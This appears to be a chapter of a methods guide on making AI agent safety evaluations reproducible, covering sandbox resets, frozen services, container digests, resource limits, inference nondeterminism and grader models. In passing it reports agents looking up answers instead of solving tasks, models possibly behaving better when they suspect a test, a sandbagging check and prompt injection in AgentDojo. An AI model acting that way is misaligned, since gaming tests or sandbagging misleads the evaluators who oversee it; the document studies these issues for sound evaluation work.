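The mock mailbox and the mock bank in the 200-task test are data too. The evaluator builds both once, saves them as files and gives them a version number. For each task, the harness then goes through the same cycle:

1. It starts a fresh sandbox and loads the 60 messages and the bank balances from the saved files.
2. The agent works on the task, and the mailbox and database change as it sends messages or moves money.
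3. The checking program compares the final state with the initial one and looks for harmful changes.
4. The harness stores the final state with the transcript and deletes the sandbox.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design to study prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an agent in text it reads, such as an email. Its environments include an office mailbox and an online bank. After each task, a fixed program uses the model's output and the environment's state before and after the run to determine whether the agent reached the goal. Anyone with the output and both states can recompute the verdict without a grading model.

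Suppose the harness in the 200-task test skips the reset. In task 116, the agent transfers $4,000 to an outside account. In task 117, it forges the invoice but moves no money. A checking program that only searches the database for outside transfers will find the one from task 116 and mark task 117 as harmful, along with every task after it. Comparing the state before and after each task prevents this error but not others. If the transfer in task 116 emptied the account, the agent can't move money in task 117 even if it tries. If the forged invoice stays in the mailbox, an agent in a later task may forward it in response to an innocent request.

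*AlphaDiana*, a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, requires every test environment to have a reset function. Without resets, *AlphaDiana* (2026) warns, later tasks may inherit hidden state, and the results then depend on task order. The problem is worse if several tasks share a mailbox and run at the same time, because their order can differ from run to run. The evaluator would then see differences between her runs and might attribute them to the model's random choice of words.

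Restarted tasks also need a reset. The evaluator restarted four tasks after the mock mail server hung, and if she kept the old sandboxes, the agent began with the remains of its own interrupted attempt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *SWE-Residual*. They had coding agents start from files left by another agent that had failed the same task but declared it complete. On DeepSWE, one of their two sources of tasks, success was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start, and the ranking of the agents reversed. In most failed runs on those tasks, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, because the agents tended to accept the work they found. The researchers selected files that looked finished but were wrong, so the remains of a crashed attempt may well do less damage, but the effects are large enough to justify a fresh sandbox for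 every restart.

Full resets can be slow. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents on phones, one takes several minutes, so the system only returns to the home screen after each episode and does a full reset occasionally. Changes to files or the clipboard can therefore carry over between episodes. Its developers welcome these leftover changes as practice for the agent, but in a safety test they would make the results harder to interpret.

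A reset can also be incomplete. OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks on Ubuntu, restores a saved virtual machine before each task. According to *AgentHijack* (2026), OSWorld then downloads the files the task needs and may open a website such as GitHub in the browser. If the site has changed since the last run, the agent starts from a different screen even though the virtual machine is identical.

Fixtures sometimes contain the answers to the tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes preparing environments for training agents and reports that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from one collection still had the finished solution on the repository's main branch. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, reports that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, the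 model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cursor made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The result still shows that a fixture's description must include the history of its files and what the agent can reach over the network. However, sandboxes have not always matched such descriptions.

### Live, recorded, simulated and frozen services

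Many agent tests involve services that evaluators don't control, such as search engines or weather data providers. They can let the agent use the real service or a more stable substitute.

| Service | What the agent gets back | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| live | a response from the real service | content, availability, access rules |
| recorded | a stored response to the same request | nothing for stored requests, but new requests have no response |
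| simulated by a program | a response computed from a saved state | nothing, if she fixes the program and the state |
| simulated by a language model | an invented but plausible response | the model and its random choices |
| frozen collection | documents from a fixed set | the search program, unless she fixes that too |

Live services can decay quickly. ToolBench, a test from 2023, has models solve tasks with thousands of online services. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44.4% of calls to those services succeeded some months later. The researchers also tried to reproduce four of ToolBench's published results. The pass rate of one model, ToolLLaMA v2, fell from 57.0% to 34.0%, while that of GPT-3.5 with the same search strategy fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%. Some of the decline may come from ToolBench's unreliable grading, which settled unclear cases at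 random. But scores also fell markedly in a separate experiment with a more stable grader, in which the researchers switched off a growing share of the working services.

Websites have the same problem. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of tasks on real websites expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the correct answer to a task can change without notice, and that sites increasingly block automated visitors.

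An evaluator who needs a live service can at least measure how much it drifts. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday online work, stores agents' outputs and judges them again 20 and 30 days later. Since the outputs are the same, a change in the score must come from the web or the judge. Five judgements of one stored run gave scores between 85.52% and 86.26%, so the judge adds less than a point of noise, and larger changes point to the web. An evaluator can also record what the service returned. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of visual web research, records the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results, because the provider doesn't reveal which version of its ranking program it is using. The records let a reader see what the agent saw, but not rerun the search.

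*StableToolBench* combines recorded, live and simulated services. When the agent calls a service, the test server first looks for a stored response to exactly the same request. If there is none, it calls the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a response from the service's documentation and up to five real examples. The server then stores the new response. When the researchers disabled half of the working services in their own tests, scores changed by no more than the usual variation.

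The stored responses cover some agents much better than others. For methods whose earlier runs helped fill the store, 96.5% to 97.0% of requests matched a stored response. For newer models, which phrase their requests differently, 75.8% to 91.4% did. The store also grows with use, so two evaluators can run the same test with different stored responses. An earlier copy with 91.6% of the final entries produced matches for only about 35% of requests. The evaluator should therefore give the store a content hash and stop the harness from adding to it during a run whose score she wants to publish.

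Descriptions also need to include the order of these steps. *Notation Matters* (2026), a more recent study that uses *StableToolBench*, describes the server as going straight from the stored responses to the simulator and doesn't mention live calls. A reader can't tell whether the server changed or the description is simplified, and only a server that makes no live calls is independent of the outside world.

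Using a model to simulate a service makes the test depend on that model's version and randomness. Guo and colleagues tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at two temperatures and considered the differences acceptable. Safety tests carry a further risk, which Debenedetti and colleagues point out: the simulating model, like the agent, could follow instructions hidden in an email. An ordinary program with a saved state is a better way to simulate a mailbox or a bank. It is also safer than a live service, which could send a forged invoice to a real customer.

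The whole web is hard to simulate, so tests of research agents use frozen collections of pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions that agents normally answer with live search. They used OpenAI's o3 to find web pages with the evidence for each answer, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them. The team also collected pages for each question that look relevant but don't contain the answer. The fixed set has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. The team dropped the other 436 questions, mostly because it couldn't collect or confirm all the evidence, so scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

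With the documents fixed, the researchers could measure the effect of the search program. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a classic method that matches words, and 70.1% with a modern search model. A commercial search provider could make a change like that overnight, and someone who tested GPT-5 before and after might attribute the 14-point gain to the model. Smaller settings also affect scores. The search tool normally showed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

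A frozen collection is much smaller than the web, so searching it could be unrealistically easy. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding millions of other documents, which made the collection almost a hundred times larger. The scores of two weaker models changed by about one to three points, rising with BM25 and falling with the modern search model. The ranking of the search methods stayed the same, but the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with their strongest agents.

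The date of a frozen collection isn't enough to identify it. *CORE* (2026), a study of research agents, uses the English Wikipedia as of 1 November 2023 in addition to *BrowseComp-Plus*. It reports keeping only articles of at least 200 characters and cutting each one off at 200,000 characters, which left 6,083,989 documents. Anyone who prepares the same copy of Wikipedia can check their document count against that number, and a different count would show that a step went differently.

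### Container images

People usually create a container image from a build recipe, a text file with commands. A recipe for the 200-task test could begin like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y postfix
RUN pip install flask
```

All three lines can have different results on different days. The publisher of the "python:3.12" image moves that label to a newer image after each bug fix. The next line installs whichever version of the mail program Postfix the package server offers that day, and the last line, which uses no lock file, does the same for the web library Flask. If the evaluator builds her image in February and a colleague builds his in August, they may run different software from the same recipe and commit.

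To avoid this, the evaluator builds the image once, stores it, and refers to it by its digest. A digest is a content hash that covers every file in the image. Her configuration then contains a line like this one, with the hash shortened here:

```yaml
image: registry.example.org/office-test@sha256:7d0c...e41a
```

Anyone who uses this line gets exactly the same files or an error message. The error appears if someone has deleted the image from the server, so the evaluator should keep an archived copy. She should also publish the recipe so that readers can see how she built the image and modify it.

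*Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises test builders to pin all dependencies and avoid live external services, so that a task behaves the same over time. An image digest fixes only the software already in the image when the container starts. Agents often install extra packages during a task and get whatever versions the package server offers that day. To prevent this, an evaluator can provide a frozen copy of the package server or install everything in advance. Epoch AI takes the second approach for FrontierMath, where the prompt lists the available mathematics libraries with their exact versions.

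### Memory and time limits

Identical images can still produce different scores on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve through the command line. The benchmark recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended amounts to setting no limit.

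Under strict enforcement, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance, even for a moment. In 5.8% of attempts, the infrastructure failed before the agent could finish. With three times the recommended resources, such failures fell to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within noise because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. With no resource limit, failures fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict enforcement.

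Most of that gain came between the threefold setting and no limit, where success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6. The extra memory also let agents use methods that were previously impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models first install a full set of data-science libraries and run out of memory before they write any code, while others program the mathematics themselves and need far less. The memory limit therefore affects which model scores better, as well as how high the scores are.

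The effect depends on the tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models on such tests unless the evaluators documented and matched their set-ups. It also recommends specifying both the memory that the machine guarantees for each task and the higher limit at which it stops the container. If the two are the same, a brief peak in memory use ends the attempt.

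There is less evidence on time limits. Anthropic names them as a factor in some set-ups but doesn't measure their effect, and the MLE-Bench comparison described earlier was too small to settle the question. A limit in seconds allows fewer steps when the machine or the model's provider is slow. This is probably why Anthropic noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, though it hasn't measured that variation. Even a stated limit can be vague. FrontierMath gives each piece of code 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware" of 2025, so someone who reruns the test in 2030 will have to decide which hardware qualifies.

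In a safety test, a harness may count these failures as harmless, along with other crashed tasks. If 5.8% of the 200 tasks failed this way, about 12 tasks would be affected, and at a harmful rate of 23% the evaluator would miss about three harmful outcomes. That is less than the chance variation of a single run, but repeating the run wouldn't average it out, because the error always goes in the same direction. The evaluator should count such failures separately and record the processor type, both memory limits, the time limit and the number of tasks running at once. Some evaluators respond to such failures by leaving tasks out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did this when it ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini.

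### The cost of freezing a test

A frozen test becomes less useful over time. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a test of how well systems extract information from web pages, criticises older benchmarks because their saved pages are often years old and no longer resemble current sites. It has systems visit live pages instead, but asks only for facts that should stay the same. The layout can still change, so a lower score next year could mean a weaker system or a more complicated page.

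Public tests also end up in training data. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had one model question others about the benchmark's problems. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce either an original fix or specific details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact code change. Similarly, a model trained on the safety test's 200 tasks might refuse exactly those and comply with slightly different ones, and every rerun would reproduce the misleadingly low compliance rate.

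A frozen fixture can also look artificial. A mailbox with 60 tidy messages, all dated the same week two years ago, differs from a real one in ways a capable model could notice. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of unsafe behavior will be too low. Human judges in the *StableToolBench* study had trouble telling simulated responses from real ones, but that is weak evidence of what a current model would detect over a long task. Fresh dates and more clutter would make the mailbox more convincing. The evaluator can generate both with a program from a recorded random seed and start date, so others can recreate the same mailbox.

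Test builders can slow down leaks by keeping tasks private. FrontierMath has 338 problems, of which only 12 are public, and Epoch AI's published scores normally come from the private ones. Outsiders can read the code and try the public problems, but a score on 12 problems has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, which is too large to verify the published scores. They have to trust Epoch AI or persuade it to run the test for them. A developer may also have access to private tasks. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

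OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings for public tasks. A canary string is unique text that test builders put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. It helps only if developers filter for it and nobody copies the tasks without it.

Test builders can also replace the tasks at fixed intervals and label each edition with its date. New tasks can't have been in the training data of older models, and the fixtures stay current. But scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, since the new tasks may be easier or harder. To relate the scores from two editions, the evaluator has to run at least one unchanged model on both, which is possible only while that model is still available.

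The two methods work well together. For the 200-task test, the evaluator could keep the current edition private and publish its content hash with the score. When the next edition replaces it, she releases the old tasks, fixtures and container image. Outsiders can then check the files against the hash to confirm that she hasn't changed them since she published the score, and rerun the test themselves. But they would have to wait for the release, and a developer may have decided to deploy the model long before then.

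## The tested model and the grading model as sources of change

An evaluator can archive her code, her mock mailbox and her container image, but often not the model. If it runs on a provider's servers, she only sends and receives text, and the provider can change anything in between. The 200-task test has this problem with both the tested model and one of its graders, which is also a language model.

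### What identifies a model

The core of a model is the weights of one snapshot, the numbers that training produced. A snapshot's output also depends on the numerical precision with which the machines store and process the weights, and on the serving software that runs them. The provider chooses both. Some providers round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, which produces a slightly different model under the same name. The serving software also applies a chat template, which turns the separate messages of a conversation into one text. Epoch AI lists outdated templates among the reasons scores for the same model differ.

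Providers can also deploy the same weights with different instructions and filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt, because the claude.ai system prompt contains safety instructions. An evaluator who tests one of these routes shouldn't report the result as if it covered the other.

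How much of this she can fix depends on how she gets the model.

| Access | What she can fix | What can still change | After the provider retires the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| downloadable weights | weights, precision, serving software | nothing, if she keeps the files and the hardware | she can still run it |
| dated version on a provider's servers | the snapshot, if the provider keeps to the date | precision, serving software, hardware, filters | she can't run it |
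| name that always points to the newest version | nothing | everything, including the snapshot | the name leads to a different model |

Model names that point to the newest version are the riskiest, because the run doesn't fail when the model changes. If an evaluator's configuration uses "example-model-latest" and a colleague runs it after the model has been updated, their configuration hashes will match although they tested different snapshots. The harness should reject such names, or look up the dated version before the run and store that instead. For downloadable weights, a content hash of the files identifies the exact version, as an image digest does for a container.

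Once a provider has retired a model version, outsiders can recompute its scores from stored transcripts but can't rerun the test. Before the shutdown date, the evaluator should therefore repeat the run a few times, so that later readers know how much the score varied by chance. She should also run the next edition of her tasks on the old model, so that scores from the two editions can be compared.

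Keeping the weights of one open model and running it with every edition is a cheap but imperfect precaution. An open model may be weaker than the models she cares about, and a change that makes the tasks harder for a weak agent may make no difference to a strong one.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The same prompt often produces different text at temperature zero, even on the evaluator's own machines. This happens although the serving software always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers.

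Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4:   1004 rounds to 1000,   1004 rounds to 1000    result 1000
1000 + (4 + 4):   4 + 4 = 8,             1008 rounds to 1010    result 1010
```

The correct sum is 1008, but the two orders give different results, both wrong. BF16, the 16-bit format in which language models commonly run, keeps only two to three significant decimal digits.

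The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. To compute each token, the model adds up long lists of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that can share the work. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums from start to finish. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which adds the same numbers in a different order. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which the evaluator can't see or control.

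Most of the resulting differences are too small to matter unless two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" came out at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead. Every later token could then differ too, because the model was continuing a different text.

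Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. From the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the operations that add up numbers with versions that use the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

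Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, meaning that the sum depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines disagrees, noting that the usual operations for generating text don't depend on which core finishes first, and that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The success of its fix is good evidence for its view. If it's right, an evaluator who runs a model alone on her own GPU, with the same requests in the same batches, can get identical output without special software, but a customer on a shared server can't.

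Agent tests are probably more exposed to this variation than single questions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about another widely used serving program, attributes the variation to changing batches and to the cache that reuses earlier work when a new prompt starts like an old one. An agent's scaffold typically resends the growing conversation at every step, so the server may find all, some or none of it in the cache. How much it finds can change the order in which it adds numbers.

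### The size of the effect and the price of removing it

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature zero in 12 hardware set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated this in three number formats: BF16, which stores 7 bits after the leading one, FP16, which stores 10, and FP32, which stores 23. The table gives the standard deviation of the score, in percentage points, across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

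| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 results means that the best and worst set-ups differed by at least six of the 30 problems. Reporting one of those scores as "deterministic, temperature zero" would have badly misled readers. Reasoning models vary more, probably because they write much longer responses and so encounter more near-ties. However, the small test exaggerates the variation. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the first model in BF16 was only 1.04 points, although over 90% of its responses diverged. The researchers didn't run large-scale tests on models with more than 70 billion parameters,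 so the size of the effect in current leading models is uncertain.

Removing the variation slows generation or increases memory use. On one GPU, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses with the standard software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving one component. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged, compared with 2.2% for FP32 on MATH500.

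Thinking Machines' method gives identical results for every batch size on one type of GPU, but another type may still give different output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes ReproFuse, which also restricts the arithmetic to a standardised operation so that different types of GPU return exactly the same bits. FP32 does not guarantee identical results even on a single GPU, but its rounding errors are so small that they rarely change a token.

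Identical output is seldom worth pursuing for the headline rate of a safety test, because a run at temperature zero follows only one path through each task. If customers use the model at temperature 1.0 and the agent forges the invoice in 30% of attempts, the deterministic run will show either a harmless agent or a harmful one, and every rerun will give the same result. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs at a non-zero temperature if the evaluator has the resources. For the first model in the table, in BF16 on AIME'24, the standard deviation across set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem to 0.4 with 64.

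Deterministic serving is more useful for finding faults. Because chance can't change the output, any difference between two transcripts must come from a changed input, and the first token that differs shows where to start looking.

### One model from several providers

Rounding errors affect scores much less than the choice of company serving an open model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and kept everything else constant. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Epoch AI's chart that among 15 providers of GLM-4.6, Together and Fireworks scored about 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%.

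Requests that kept failing counted as wrong answers, so the gap only partly reflects the quality of the answers. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived. Others returned empty responses or cut responses off below their advertised limit. Some responses exceeded the ten-minute time limit, and a few repeated the same passage until they ran out of tokens. Fireworks did well through its own API, but through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, it returned errors and incomplete responses. The evaluator therefore needs to record the route as well as the provider.

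If a safety test counts empty responses as harmless, 30 of them in 200 tasks would reduce the measured rate of harmful responses from its true value of 23% to about 20%.

Epoch AI found that providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3, and it expects the bugs responsible to disappear over time. But people most want a safety result in the weeks after a release. The developer's own API could serve as a reference, but it often protects data less well than other providers do, so evaluators may not want to send it private tasks. Epoch AI's workaround is to try to reproduce known scores through a provider before using it for anything else. For the 200-task test, an afternoon spent running a public benchmark would reveal an incomplete response or an ignored setting before it could affect the harmful rate.

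### Faults on the developer's own servers

Using a model directly through its developer doesn't remove the risk. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | from 5 August; Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platform by 16 September |
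| a wrong setting made unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in English text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| the same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | from late August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

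All three faults were in the infrastructure, so a dated model name would have stayed the same before, during and after them. The first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The errors were clustered, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. An agent test sends up to 30 requests per task, so the fault could have spoiled some tasks completely and left others untouched.

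Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't affect these outside platforms.

Setting the temperature to zero did not protect against this either. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always have picked that token. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the compiler bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

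Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reveal the decline users were reporting. The company says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a developer with full access to its servers needed weeks to find these faults, an outsider with one run of 200 tasks has little chance of noticing them.

She can at least compare her dates with the provider's incident records. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its status site, shows when the company investigated, when it added Opus 3 to the affected models and that it closed the incident on 17 September. The record appeared weeks after the first fault began, so she should look again a month or two after her run. The comparison works only if she stored the time and platform of each request. She can also send a few dozen fixed prompts at the start, middle and end of each run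 and compare the results with earlier ones. This check would miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, but such a fault would rarely change the score much.

### Scores from snapshots that outsiders don't have

Sometimes the developer tested a model it never released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that most results come from the final, public snapshot. For dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, Anthropic also tested several snapshots from earlier in training. Some had gone through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only", meaning Anthropic had removed the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, and many of the published results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

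Anthropic calls this approach conservative, and there are good safety reasons for it. A capability test is meant to measure what the model could do for someone misusing it. If the released model refuses a question about a virus, the test records a failure, even though someone who gets around the refusal might get a correct answer. A helpful-only snapshot shows the ability more directly. If an earlier snapshot with similar weights does better than the final one, better prompting or a little extra training might also recover that ability from the released model. Anthropic has kept using helpful-only versions, and its tests of Opus 5 found that version well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, which refusals from the released model could not have shown.

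The drawback is that nobody outside the company can rerun these tests on the model that produced the score. If a university team runs the same biology tasks on the public Opus 4.6 and gets a lower score, the cause could be a different snapshot, the public model's refusals, chance or a mistake in either test.

Choosing the highest score also biases the result upward by chance. Suppose five snapshots are equally able and each would solve 50% of 100 tasks on average. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the highest of the five will be about 56% on average. That bias is harmless, even welcome, when the aim is to rule out a danger. It is a problem in a comparison of two models if the developer tested more snapshots of one than of the other.

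Developers could keep the cautious method and make it easier to check by naming the snapshot next to each score, stating how many snapshots they tested, and adding the released model's score on the same tasks. Outsiders could then reproduce at least that last score. Tests of how a model is inclined to behave, such as the 200-task test, should always be run on the released snapshot, because customers will never use the others.

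### The grading model is a second model under test

The Opus 4.6 card also contains a result that depends on five models. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's description of a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from four versions of the model (two partly trained snapshots, the final version and a helpful-only version) and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. Repeating this check would require the transcripts and the exact version of Sonnet 4.5.

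Everything that identifies a tested model also identifies a grading model, including the provider and the precision. The grader has its own prompt, a rubric that defines what counts as harmful, and a rule for reading its verdict. In the 200-task test, the record could look like this:

```yaml
grader_model: example-grader-2026-01-15
grader_provider: developer's own API
grader_temperature: 0.0
grading_prompt: grade_4.txt
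rubric_version: 2.1
transcript_parts: messages and tool calls, no private reasoning
verdict_rule: JSON field "verdict"; two retries, then "ungraded"
runs_per_transcript: 3
last_checked: 2026-02-03
```

Changing the grader can matter more than changing the tested model, because it affects every model's scores at once. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, studied this with eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and legal questions. They had graders of different sizes judge the same stored conversations and compared the verdicts with GPT-5's. Their main measure was the critical-miss rate, the share of cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity and the other grader rated low or a pass. The smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, missed 44%. Graders with 35 and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% when compared with its own earlier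 verdicts.

GPT-5 can be wrong, so some of these "misses" may be its own mistakes. The measure is still better than the usual correlation between scores, because a grader can rank models correctly while missing the worst cases. Gautam and colleagues treat any change of grader as a new measuring instrument whose absolute scores aren't comparable with the old ones. A change of grader has less effect on the difference between two models' scores, as long as the same grader judged both, because a grader that is too lenient tends to be lenient towards both.

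### Graders and reworded policies

Editing the rubric can change verdicts even if its meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave graders agent transcripts and a written safety policy, then reworded the policy. They changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people had to agree that a new version preserved the meaning in six respects, such as scope and exceptions.

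The researchers first ran each grader three times with an identical prompt at temperature zero to measure how often its verdicts differed between runs. They then subtracted that rate from the share of verdicts that changed after rewording.

| Grader | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes, all rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
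| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

For Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, the overall effect was statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the small graders if the researchers hadn't subtracted its ordinary noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the group, showed no extra changes.

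The graders' verdicts did depend on the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Verdicts should change with the policy, but this also means that a small, deliberate edit to a rubric can halve the harmful rate. Rubrics therefore need version numbers as much as task data do.

Weng and colleagues combine their measures into a single score between 0 and 1, which should carry little weight. They chose its scale so that the worst result they observed would score near 0.03. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 0.54, mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear-cut cases. But rewording caused no extra changes in that grader, so those changes may just be its ordinary noise. The separate measures are more informative, but even they don't transfer from one policy to another. GPT-5.4-mini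 was the least affected of the small graders under the first policy and the most affected under a second, so an evaluator needs to test her grader with her own rubric.

Technical failures can affect the results far more than wording does. Gemini often returned verdicts that the program couldn't read. Counting each of those as a changed verdict raised its rate of extra changes from 7.6% to 26.6%.

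### Testing a new grader before it replaces the old one

Sooner or later the evaluator will have to change her grading model, if only because the provider retires it. Stored transcripts let her compare the old and new graders without running the agent again:

1. She selects transcripts from several models, including borderline cases, and fixes the set with a content hash.
2. She runs the old grader on them three times and counts how often it disagrees with itself.
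3. She runs the new grader three times with the same prompt and rubric, and takes the majority verdict for each grader.
4. She compares the verdicts task by task and reads every transcript on which the graders disagree.
5. She accepts or rejects the new grader by a rule that she wrote down before step 3.

For the 200 transcripts of the first run, the comparison might look like this:

| | New grader: harmful | New grader: safe |
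|---|---|---|
| Old grader: harmful | 36 | 11 |
| Old grader: safe | 8 | 145 |

The harmful rate falls only from 23.5% to 22%, but 19 verdicts change. If the old grader disagrees with itself on 2% of transcripts, that noise would explain about four of the changes. The evaluator reads the other cases and finds that seven of the 11 in the top right involve a forged invoice without a transfer, like task 117. The new grader tends to miss this kind of harm. A future model that forges many invoices but moves no money would therefore get a low harmful rate, even though the two graders' overall rates were close in this test. She can revise the grading prompt and repeat the comparison, preferably on transcripts that she didn't use while revising it.

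When she does switch, she raises the task's version number and regrades the stored transcripts of older models, so that the same grader has scored old and new models. Anthropic similarly corrected its published scores for Opus 4.6 after improving its program for detecting cheating. On BrowseComp, the program flagged three more solutions by a single agent. Anthropic marked them as wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The program also flagged 11 solutions by a multi-agent system. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. It would have fallen to about 85.9% if Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong. The changelog states which rule applied to each score, so readers can make this calculation themselves.

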